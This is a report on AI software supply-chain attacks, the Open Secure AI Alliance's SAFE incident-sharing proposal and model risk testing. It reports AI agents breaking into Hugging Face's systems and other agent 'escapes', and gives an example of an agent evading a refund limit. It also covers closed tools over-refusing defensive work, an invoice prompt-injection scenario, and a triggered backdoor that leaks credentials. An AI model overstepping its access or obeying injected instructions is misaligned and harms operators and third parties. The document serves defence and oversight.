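### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets applications use models from many suppliers. Operators can attach guardrails to it, and it often stores the keys to their accounts with each supplier. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. They had first compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities.

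Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, gives a timeline of the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build process on GitHub and took an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials around 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, which runs the scanner inside other projects' build processes. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it somewhere else. Build processes that still used the moved tags ran a script that stole credentials before running the usual scan, so the output looked normal.

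LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy as a security check. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM attack to a token exposed through Trivy, and Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to one campaign. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the maintainers believe the two are connected. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process and leaving the source code on GitHub unchanged. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started.

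According to LiteLLM, the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The number of downloads should be roughly

$$N = r \times u \times T$$

where $r$ is the usual number of installations per minute, $u$ is the share that fetch whatever version is newest, and $T$ is the number of minutes the bad version is available. PyPI gives LiteLLM's usual rate as 15 to 20 million installations a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute. In 40 minutes, that would come to no more than 80,000 downloads, even if every installation fetched a bad version. PyPI's longer period fits the count much better, unless traffic was unusually heavy that morning. It implies that between 40% and 50% of installations took the newest version automatically.

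The number of victims was smaller than the number of downloads, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day. Still, The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A single employee's password may be enough to put a domain in such an archive, so this is not a count of companies that attackers broke into. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers also made public 70 private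 repositories belonging to LiteLLM's maker.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt the release process. The new protections, listed in IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, included signed Docker images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run) and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October 2026, attackers used this process to release another credential stealer as LiteLLM 1.107.0, which LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" (LiteLLM, 2026).

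The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the maintainers' final analysis. On 27 May, someone put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With this access, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens, then used one to start the release and another to approve it. The laptop rule would have hindered the attacker, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes.

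The security firm Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads. Based on Help Net Security's figure of 23 million weekly downloads for LiteLLM, about 21% of installations fetched the new version while it was available, roughly half the share in March. More operators may have learned to control their updates, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different counts.

### Shai-Hulud and Miasma

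Other attackers automated the theft of maintainers' credentials. The Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026 used worms, or self-copying programs, that spread through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Miasma ran as soon as someone installed an infected package, searched for credentials, and tried to add itself to any other packages the victim could publish. The first wave, on 1 June, infected at least 32 releases from the software company Red Hat, with a combined total of about 80,000 downloads a week. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in a later wave, attackers took over one maintainer's account and updated more than 20 package versions in less than three seconds.

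A related campaign in May 2026, called Mini Shai-Hulud, reached AI software. According to LiteLLM, it affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was Mistral's library for calling its models. Operators install many guardrails from PyPI in the same way, though Mistral's library is not a guardrail. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the library.

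### Open code, automatic installation and small teams

These attacks have three possible causes: publishing source code, automatic installation from public registries, and small maintainer teams.

None of the attackers needed to find a flaw by reading the infected package's code, and a stolen publishing token works just as well if the source is private. But public development did give them some openings. LiteLLM's master key leaked because someone had put it in a public repository. PyPI also warns that outsiders can trigger some projects' release workflows and insert commands, for example through the title of a proposed change. A company that develops its code in private has fewer such openings, although its employees can still lose a token.

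Automatic installation caused far more of the damage, and it can also cause damage through closed software. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' closed network-management software. Customers installed the update because it came from their supplier. Closed products also contain open packages. The Atlantic Council reports that an attack on Axios, a developer tool, affected OpenAI in April 2026 and could have let attackers abuse the certificate that identifies OpenAI's software on Macs.

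Lack of staff explains the XZ case well, since the original maintainer had worked mostly alone and welcomed help. It explains the other cases less well, because Aqua sells security products, Red Hat is a large company, and LiteLLM has paying customers. Aqua and LiteLLM both knew that credentials had leaked but left some of them working, a mistake that a closed-software company of any size can also make.

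The Trivy attack did not affect Aqua's commercial products, and the October attack did not affect LiteLLM's enterprise customers who used a private registry. These cases do not necessarily show that closed software is safer. Aqua credits a separate build process and a security review that delays each open-source release before it enters the commercial product, and users of the free software can also wait before adopting a release. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image, which anyone could download, was safe because it installed pinned versions of its components.

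Dependence on a few popular packages makes all these causes more dangerous, because it raises $r$. Phoenix Security (2026) counts more than 10,000 automated workflows that used Trivy's official Actions. Security tools are especially attractive targets because, as Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs points out in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, they run in places likely to contain valuable credentials. The Trivy compromise put every build process that ran the altered version at risk, even those with nothing else wrong, whereas a malicious model that the shared scanner picklescan misses endangers only people who load it.

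Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, recommends small custom programs instead of long chains of dependencies, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). LiteLLM's escape in May supports his advice. But a company that writes its own gateway or guardrail also has to find and fix all the flaws in it.

### How quickly people noticed

The best argument for openness is that people noticed most of these attacks within hours. The times in the table run from the first malicious change to the first report or known detection.

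| Attack | Noticed after | Malicious version available for |
|---|---|---|
| XZ, 2024 | about 5 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Trivy, 19 March 2026 | 2 h 55 min | 3 h 20 min (scanner), about 12 h (GitHub Action) |
| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, 27 March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | at most 6 min | 1 h 44 min |

The same campaign also reached Telnyx, a library for a telephone service. The Trivy times come from Aqua, which credits its own team with identifying the attack. The six-minute figure comes from TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), which reports that several security firms spotted the October release independently of LiteLLM. Researchers also identified the first wave of Miasma on the day it began.

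These people did not find the attacks by reading public source code, which was clean in both LiteLLM cases. In March, Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware because it crashed inside his code editor. A bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine failed. Trend Micro (2026) argues that if the attackers had written better code, "we would not have noticed". McMahon confirmed his suspicion with help from Claude and reported the malware to PyPI, which received 13 user reports in all.

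Public distribution helped detection more than public source code did. Anyone can download a new release from PyPI within seconds of its publication, and security firms do this automatically. A supplier that sends updates only to paying customers gives outsiders much less chance to check them. FireEye, a security company that used SolarWinds' software, found the backdoor in it about nine months after the first infected updates went out. Once people were suspicious, public source code let them compare the package with the repository and see what the attackers had added.

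Comparing hours with months is still unfair to closed software, because the SolarWinds attackers were spies who tried to stay hidden, whereas the LiteLLM attackers took as many credentials as they could before someone stopped them. XZ is a better comparison, since its attacker was also patient, but one open case and one closed case don't establish a general rate. These times also exclude attacks that nobody has noticed.

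Detection also protects people only if someone then removes the package. If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM at the first report in March, about 62,000 downloads would still have occurred, assuming a steady rate. Removal at the six-minute mark in October would have cut the total from 49,000 to about 2,800. Even prompt removal doesn't recover what attackers have already taken. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Victims have to replace every exposed credential, and to do that they need to know what happened. Robert (2026), a critic of Aqua's response, notes that Aqua took 13 days to publish a usefully detailed account of the Trivy attack.

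### Which remedies would have worked

An operator who pins a package keeps installing one exact version until someone deliberately changes it. A lock file does this for every package an application uses and also records a hash of each file, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. Pinning an earlier version would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks.

Pinning could also have stopped the attack at Trivy. A version tag is an unreliable pin because attackers can move it, as they did on 19 March. Aqua now advises projects to pin to a full commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. If LiteLLM had pinned every part of Trivy by hash, the altered version would not have run in its build process, and the attackers would have needed another way to get LiteLLM's token.

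A pinned version doesn't receive security fixes, however. As a middle ground, PyPI suggests a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release younger than, for example, three days. Even a one-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, though not the XZ attack. Operators who wait rely on others to examine the release first. In March, detection depended partly on a user whose machine crashed, but the October detections suggest that automated scanners can do much of this checking without anyone being harmed first.

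Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a serious flaw, because the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Some update tools therefore skip the cooldown for security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) instead announces a private registry that will distribute fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public gets them. This protects organisations in the registry sooner, but leaves everyone else running vulnerable software for longer without a warning.

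Maintainers can sign releases much as publishers sign models. The March attackers uploaded their files outside LiteLLM's normal process, so the files would have lacked a signature from that process, but this would have stopped the attack only if users' installers had required one. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's build process a short-lived credential for each release so that the project doesn't have to store a permanent token. This would probably have stopped the March attack as it was carried out, because the attackers published five days after the Trivy compromise, by which time a short-lived credential would have expired.

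Neither measure stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the process that signed and published the package. But the Docker image's build record listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. Checking the signature alone would not have caught the mismatch, but an installer that compared the recorded name with the expected one could have rejected the image.

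With reproducible builds, anyone who builds a package from the same source gets an identical file. Independent builders can publish hashes of their builds, and an installer can refuse a package that doesn't match. This check would have exposed both false LiteLLM releases, since the malware was not in the official source, but an installer would have had to wait for the independent builds to block them. The check would also have exposed XZ's altered build script if the builders had used the repository instead of the release archive. It offers no protection when a trusted maintainer puts all the malicious code in the source.

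The effect of funding maintainers is harder to judge. The non-profit project Alpha-Omega pays for the two PyPI security specialists who worked with LiteLLM's team during the March attack, so funding clearly helped with the response. More staff at Aqua might have replaced all the exposed credentials on 1 March, which would probably have prevented the later Trivy attack and the theft of LiteLLM's token. After March, LiteLLM paid for an outside audit and started a bug bounty, which together led to repairs of several serious flaws, but the master key that someone had flagged in May still worked in October.

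## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its incident-sharing proposal

After the attack on Trivy, users waited 13 days for Aqua to publish a detailed account. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies that develop and promote open security tools, has proposed fixed deadlines for sharing such information about incidents involving AI agents. Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

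### Members and governance

More than 35 partners took part in the launch, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Eight days later the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia must have updated its launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, because the 122 "inaugural partners" it lists include Amazon, which joined on 4 August. The list counts Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub separately, as it does IBM and Red Hat. It is a better measure of interest in the alliance than of work done.

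Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still absent from the alliance on 9 October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more companies, but did not say that OpenAI was one of them.

The absent companies don't necessarily oppose open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta have released some, and Tech.eu cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance. The letter raised concerns about possible bans on open-weight models, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*. Companies can also publish security tools without joining, as Meta did with LlamaFirewall and OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard. Membership matters much more for sharing incidents,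 because the proposed deadlines would bind only participating organisations.

Nvidia transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued its own press release on 14 September. The foundation now decides who may join, which reduces Nvidia's control over the alliance, though not over the tools it contributes. The foundation is less clearly neutral about openness, since it was a founding member of the alliance and campaigns for open models.

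### The Hugging Face investigation

The alliance's founding example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion. Investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. One person would need about 140 hours to read them at 30 seconds each, so using a language model made sense. But according to Nvidia, closed AI tools blocked essential parts of the work because they could not distinguish attackers from defenders. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

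The refusals were false positives. Anyone who investigates an attack has to ask about the attacker's commands and code, and a filter that receives only this text has little basis for distinguishing investigators from attackers. GLM 5.2 did the work for the people who ran it without solving that problem, and attackers can download the same model.

The example is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model that no supplier can withhold. Hugging Face could also keep its logs, which might have contained passwords or customer data, on its own machines. If it had depended on OpenAI's models, it would have needed the cooperation of the company whose agents had attacked it.

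The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence for open security tooling. Hugging Face needed only to run a model, not to inspect it for faults or repair it. A closed supplier could have met the same need by approving the investigators in advance for a version with fewer restrictions. Some alliance members already have a similar arrangement. IT Brew notes that Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation take part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic provides access to its closed Mythos model for security work. Such programmes suit large, well-known organisations, but a small company that discovers an intrusion may have no time to apply.

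The number of actions also does not show how well GLM 5.2 interpreted them. Nvidia gives no error rate and no comparison with ordinary log-analysis software. It says the model helped contain the intrusion, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* goes further, saying Hugging Face used the model to repel the attack. Defenders can use an analysis of past actions to identify the affected accounts and machines, but someone still has to cut off the intruder's access.

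### Old projects and new ones

Nvidia gave a longer list of members' contributions on 4 August, in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The projects range from checking an agent's identity to recovering after a failure. Several are much older than the alliance.

| Project | Contributor | Purpose | Status when listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights without executable code | Available since 2022 |
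| garak | Nvidia | Tests models with packaged attacks | In use by 2024 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red teaming | In use by 2024 |
| NOOA | Nvidia | Makes agents easier to test and trace | New at the launch |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Classifies unsafe content | Released on 4 August 2026 |
| asago | Red Hat | Turns an organisation's written rules into limits on its agents | Described as new |
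| Examples of agent identity checks | Okta | Show how agents can connect securely to business applications | In development |
| Recovery features | LangChain | Let agents resume interrupted work from a saved state | In development |

Even the new projects probably began before the alliance did. Mistral released Shieldstral eight days after the alliance launched, which is hardly enough time to train and test a guard model. A common list may help operators find these tools, but listing a tool doesn't make it safer.

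Uber's contribution has better evidence of use. The company has published key components of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from prompt to outcome. Nvidia reports that Uber's own version handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. Other companies get only the published components, so they may not be able to reproduce Uber's results.

The alliance also builds on Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a month earlier, on 25 June. Akrites sets up a shared incident-response team and a single process for disclosing vulnerabilities in important open-source software. Its founding members promised engineers and money. In Anthropic's figures for ordinary open-source software, new reports outnumbered patches by about seven to one between May and November, so engineers who can write patches may help more than another scanner.

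### NOOA

Nvidia's main new contribution at the launch was NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent (NOOA), a research framework for building an agent's harness. Its code is on GitHub. Nvidia says NOOA integrates the harness more closely with the model, and that this makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace, audit and govern.

In object-oriented programming, developers group data with the functions that act on it. Suppose a shop builds a refund agent this way. Each order is an object that contains the price, the payment status and a function for issuing a refund. A programmer can test this function without running the language model, for example by requesting a refund larger than the price and checking that the function rejects it. When the agent is running, the harness can record every call to the function, so an auditor can trace a disputed refund back to the customer's message. The shop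 might also require a manager's approval for any refund above £200.

An outsider who reads this code might notice that the agent can avoid the limit by issuing two refunds of £150. The shop can fix that with a few lines that add up all the refunds on an order. But the outsider can't tell from the harness whether the model will believe a customer's false story about a broken kettle.

Nvidia announced NOOA without measurements of how many more faults developers find when they use it. A harness can also miss actions that don't pass through it, as Toyoda and colleagues found with a different harness. To control those actions, operators need something beneath the harness, such as Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see, touch and do.

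### How SAFE would work

The alliance's incident-sharing proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), also depends on records from the harness. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft it, and the Linux Foundation published the draft on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The drafters invited AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers and independent researchers to take part. Governments could join as observers but would have no control.

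Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require members to report incidents in which an AI agent enters a third party's system without authorisation. For example, a member testing an agent's hacking skills would have to report the agent getting into another company's real server, even if the member believed the network was simulated. Members would also report breaches of confidential information, certain near misses, and cases in which an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission.

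The member would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence, including human approvals. An investigator could use this evidence to check whether the operator had given the agent too much access or the agent had found a way around its limits. But an archive of working credentials would be valuable to thieves, as the LiteLLM attacks showed. Members could reduce that risk by recording which credential the agent used and then replacing it.

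The member would then have a series of deadlines. The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive and the others from Axios.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send an initial confidential report to SAFE |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
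| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

SAFE would compare reports to find controls that fail repeatedly. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the people who operate it, and the software it depends on. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE could then publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. In the example, it might publish a test that places a server just outside an agent's permitted range and checks whether the agent leaves it alone. Any developer could run this test, even one that had never reported an incident. Microsoft's RAMPART, another project on the alliance's list, already turns incidents into tests that developers can rerun whenever their software changes.

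The individual reports would stay confidential, while the preliminary reports and the recommendations could become public. The 30-day deadline has broad exceptions for security, legal and investigative reasons, so a company that feared a lawsuit might be able to delay publication for a long time.

SAFE is still a draft. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it as a current request for comments, and it had no launch date or way to file a report. It therefore has no record yet of incidents shared or failures prevented.

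### Why pilots report their mistakes

SAFE's designers modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, compared an agent's harness to an aircraft's flight recorder and told Axios that it "has visibility into everything the agent is doing". Toyoda and colleagues' results suggest that this is too optimistic, because an agent that starts a separate process may leave an incomplete record in the harness. An investigator would also need logs from the operating system and the network.

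Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported to NASA in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction to stay clear of a restricted area. Accascina thought he had clearance to enter and briefly clipped its corner. The misunderstanding didn't cause an accident, but it could have on another day. He could report it safely because NASA doesn't punish pilots and has no commercial stake in the outcome. NASA also protected his identity, and prompt reporting gave him limited immunity for an unintended violation.

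SAFE would keep reports confidential, but Axios notes that it has no formal safe harbour to legally protect companies that disclose damaging information. The alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said companies had pushed back very little, although they risk little by supporting a proposal that does not yet bind anyone.

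A simple model shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Let $C$ be the cost to a company of admitting an incident, $q$ the chance that the incident will come out anyway, and $P$ the extra penalty if it turns out that the company hid it. On cost alone, the company should report if $C < q(C+P)$, which is the same as

$$P > \frac{1-q}{q}\,C$$

If half of all hidden incidents come out, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $C$, the cost of admitting it. If only one in ten comes out, the penalty has to exceed $9C$. Immunity makes reporting more attractive by lowering $C$.

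Justin Philip Flores makes a similar point in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot files a report, but outsiders usually can't see what a company's agents are doing. According to Flores, the public learned of recent escapes by AI agents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Some companies didn't know about the escapes themselves at first. At Alibaba, he writes, a cloud firewall caught the agent, and its developers took the activity for an ordinary security incident before tracing it to their own training run. A duty to report doesn't help if the operator doesn't know about the incident.

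Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists. This may be its most realistic early benefit. If ten companies describe similar failures in the same categories, a reviewer can notice a pattern that each company would miss on its own. However, TinyFish warns that the required evidence also determines which incidents such a system can record. An operator that keeps poor records may have little to submit after a serious failure, so a count of complete reports could make careful operators look worse than careless ones.

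Accascina's main objection is to who would run the exchange. NASA is a public body, while the participating organisations would run SAFE and governments would only observe. He proposes that SAFE keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that others can review. The company whose system failed could point out specific risks in publishing, but it should not be the only judge of them. This change to the draft would be worthwhile because developers outside the alliance use many of the same models and tools.

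### FLARE-AI and flaws that have not caused an incident

SAFE mainly collects reports from organisations whose systems have failed or nearly failed. Outsiders often find flaws before that happens, and FLARE-AI is a system for reporting them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes the problems that led to it. A developer may have several inboxes for different kinds of report, and few people know about the public bodies that coordinate vulnerability reports. As a result, many people who find jailbreaks post them on social media.

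Another problem is that one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. The finder then has to report it to each company separately, and the companies may ask for different information and classify harms differently. If 20 jailbreaks each affect five developers, the finders have to file 100 reports, but a shared system that passed each report to every affected developer would reduce that to 20. Trendyol, for example, sent its report on LlamaFirewall to Meta. If the same inputs also fooled other companies' guard models, that report did not warn those companies.

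Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had proposed much of the necessary structure. It set out a standard report form, rewards for finding flaws, and legal wording that developers could adopt to protect people who test their systems in good faith. It also recommended a central organisation to sort reports and coordinate the response.

| | SAFE | Flaw reporting (FLARE-AI and the Stanford proposals) |
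|---|---|---|
| Typical reporter | The company whose agent failed | An outsider who tested a system |
| Subject | An incident or near miss | A weakness, whether or not it has caused harm |
| Main evidence | Records of what the agent did | A description that lets others reproduce the flaw |
| Main obstacle | Companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity | Finders lack legal protection and a clear place to report |

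The two approaches would work best together. A flaw report can prevent an incident if the developer acts on it in time. An incident report can show which controls failed in practice, including in ways no tester thought to look for. If SAFE's reviewers found that an incident had exploited a jailbreak reported months earlier, they would know that the flaw had been found but not properly fixed.

### The alliance and its critics

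The alliance's central argument, as Boitano told IT Brew, is that independent researchers can review companies' solutions, question their assumptions and find blind spots. The argument is strongest for agents, because an agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and a third's tools, and the fault may lie in how they interact. None of those companies can easily find such a fault if the others keep their code private. Outsiders have also found faults in open AI tools that the makers had missed. JFrog and Promptfoo, for instance, found flaws in picklescan that the maintainers then fixed for every user.

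Nvidia goes too far, however, in claiming that community-driven defence has "no single point of failure". JFrog, an alliance member, used nearly the same words to criticise the industry's dependence on picklescan. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that people have already planted malicious code in open-source projects and spread it at scale. He expects more projects to sign their code, but signing did not stop the second LiteLLM attack because the attacker controlled the signing process.

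Gene Moody of the software company Action1 raised a different objection, telling Infosecurity Magazine that anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can change or remove its safety controls, because they are just more software. He is right about hostile operators, but a bank or hospital that installs the controls for its own protection has no reason to remove them. Nvidia acknowledges that people can strip guardrails from open models, but argues that keeping weights closed doesn't stop determined attackers from seeking or exploiting powerful AI.

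A more serious problem for SAFE is that the largest laboratories haven't joined. If SAFE's deadlines had run from 21 July, when Flores says OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the confidential report would have been due on 27 July, a public account on 20 August and an update on repairs on 19 October. None of these deadlines would have applied to OpenAI, because it isn't a member. Hugging Face could have supplied records of what the agents did on its systems, but OpenAI had the agents' prompts and permissions, the part of the flight recorder an investigator would most want.

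OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may create their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to a Hindi-language ETV Bharat article (2026) based on reporting by The Information. The three companies hope to start it by early 2027. It would set practical standards for their public safety commitments, but they have not decided whether it would also evaluate models. If SAFE and SAFA both collected incident reports but did not share them, reviewers at each might miss a failure common to open and closed systems.

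Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, wants the large laboratories to take part and wants agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope. If the refund agent empties the shop's account, for example, the shop might blame the model's developer, the author of the harness or the contractor who set the limits. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so the shop may have no claim against the author of a free harness. Uncertainty about liability also discourages reporting, because a frank account of which control failed could help the other side in court.

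### Nvidia's commercial interest

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models. Companies that download a free model need hardware to run it, so wider use of open models can bring Nvidia more customers. The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that when many organisations can build on capable models, competition extends to "chips, applications, and services". Nvidia also sells chips to closed laboratories, but Google and Amazon design their own chips as well, which gives Nvidia a reason to want many smaller buyers.

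Nvidia also has a political interest. When the alliance started, the US government was considering whether to restrict access to models such as the Chinese one that Hugging Face had used, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nvidia used the launch to urge policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions. Weatherford told Tech.eu that Nvidia was trying to "get in front of" the conversation about regulation. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, suspects that many new AI security initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments do, and Weatherford's comment supports this.

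On 3 September, the day after the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Hugging Face supplied the alliance's founding example, helped draft SAFE and hosts many of the models that the alliance's tools protect. The purchase would put two of the five companies that led the drafting under one owner, although the draft recommends that no single vendor control SAFE's findings.

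Nvidia's reasons for publishing its tools don't make them less useful. If garak gives a wrong verdict, anyone can read the detector and correct it. Commercial interest matters more in decisions that outsiders can't check, and SAFE would have to make many of those. For example, if an incident exposed a fault in an Nvidia harness or in Hugging Face's systems, SAFE would have to decide how much of the confidential report to publish.

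## Nvidia's Model Risk Bench and independent tests of open models

Nvidia released Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, four months after it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. The suite combines definitions of risks, tests for them, and methods for training a model to do better. On the same day, the security company Gray Swan published the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models. One of Nvidia's open-weight models did worst in the tracker's prompt injection test.

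According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Nvidia developed the suite with Microsoft and other alliance members and announced it at a conference in Washington. Much of the conference was about open models. The main announcement was an open-weight model due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*. Nvidia hopes companies will run such models themselves, on its chips, and those companies need a way to judge whether a model is safe enough.

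### What Nvidia released

The suite's risk definitions come from a taxonomy that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the taxonomy groups 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. The companies keep it on GitHub, where anyone can propose revisions.

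Other companies contributed tests, training methods and safeguards. ITHome reports that Cisco's contribution includes models and tools for checking code, inspecting an agent's tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on a monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. An operator could use it to intervene even when the model doesn't refuse.

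Infosecurity Magazine reports that the suite is on GitHub but doesn't name a licence. With so many contributors, the tests, models and training data may have different licences, so a company should check each part's licence before building on it.

### One risk through the cycle

Nvidia intends for developers to define a risk, test a model for it, train the model against the weaknesses they find, and test it again. For example, a building firm might want an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice for the agent to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

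The firm has to decide what counts as a failure. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. That definition makes sense for studying hidden attacks, but the building firm would lose its money even if the agent mentioned the new account number in a log that nobody read until the next day. The firm should therefore count every diverted payment.

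Before testing how the model behaves, the firm should check that it has the file the developer published. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to do this first, using cryptographic signatures. Help Net Security describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and the altered model handed over a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger. A test that didn't include the trigger would have missed the backdoor.

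The firm can then give the agent a set of poisoned invoices and count the diverted payments. It also needs ordinary invoices, including some with genuine instructions, such as a request to quote a reference number. *Fortress*, a test of how models respond to dangerous requests, similarly pairs each of its more than 1,010 harmful prompts with a harmless one. A model gets one score for harmful answers and another for unnecessary refusals. The test comes from Scale AI, one of the suite's contributors.

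If too many attacks succeed, the firm can train the model further, which is called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. A model rewarded only for ignoring hidden instructions could earn the reward by refusing every invoice. Alice, a company that supplies attack data for testing and training AI models, has built training environments that also measure whether the model completes the legitimate task.

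The firm then tests the model again, preferably with invoices it didn't use in training. It should repeat the test after any later change, because fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks.

### How much 100 prompts can show

Alice has seven test sets of 100 prompts each. Suppose the firm uses a set of that size and 30 attacks succeed. If the prompts are a random sample of the attacks the firm might face, the standard error of an attack success rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

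$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

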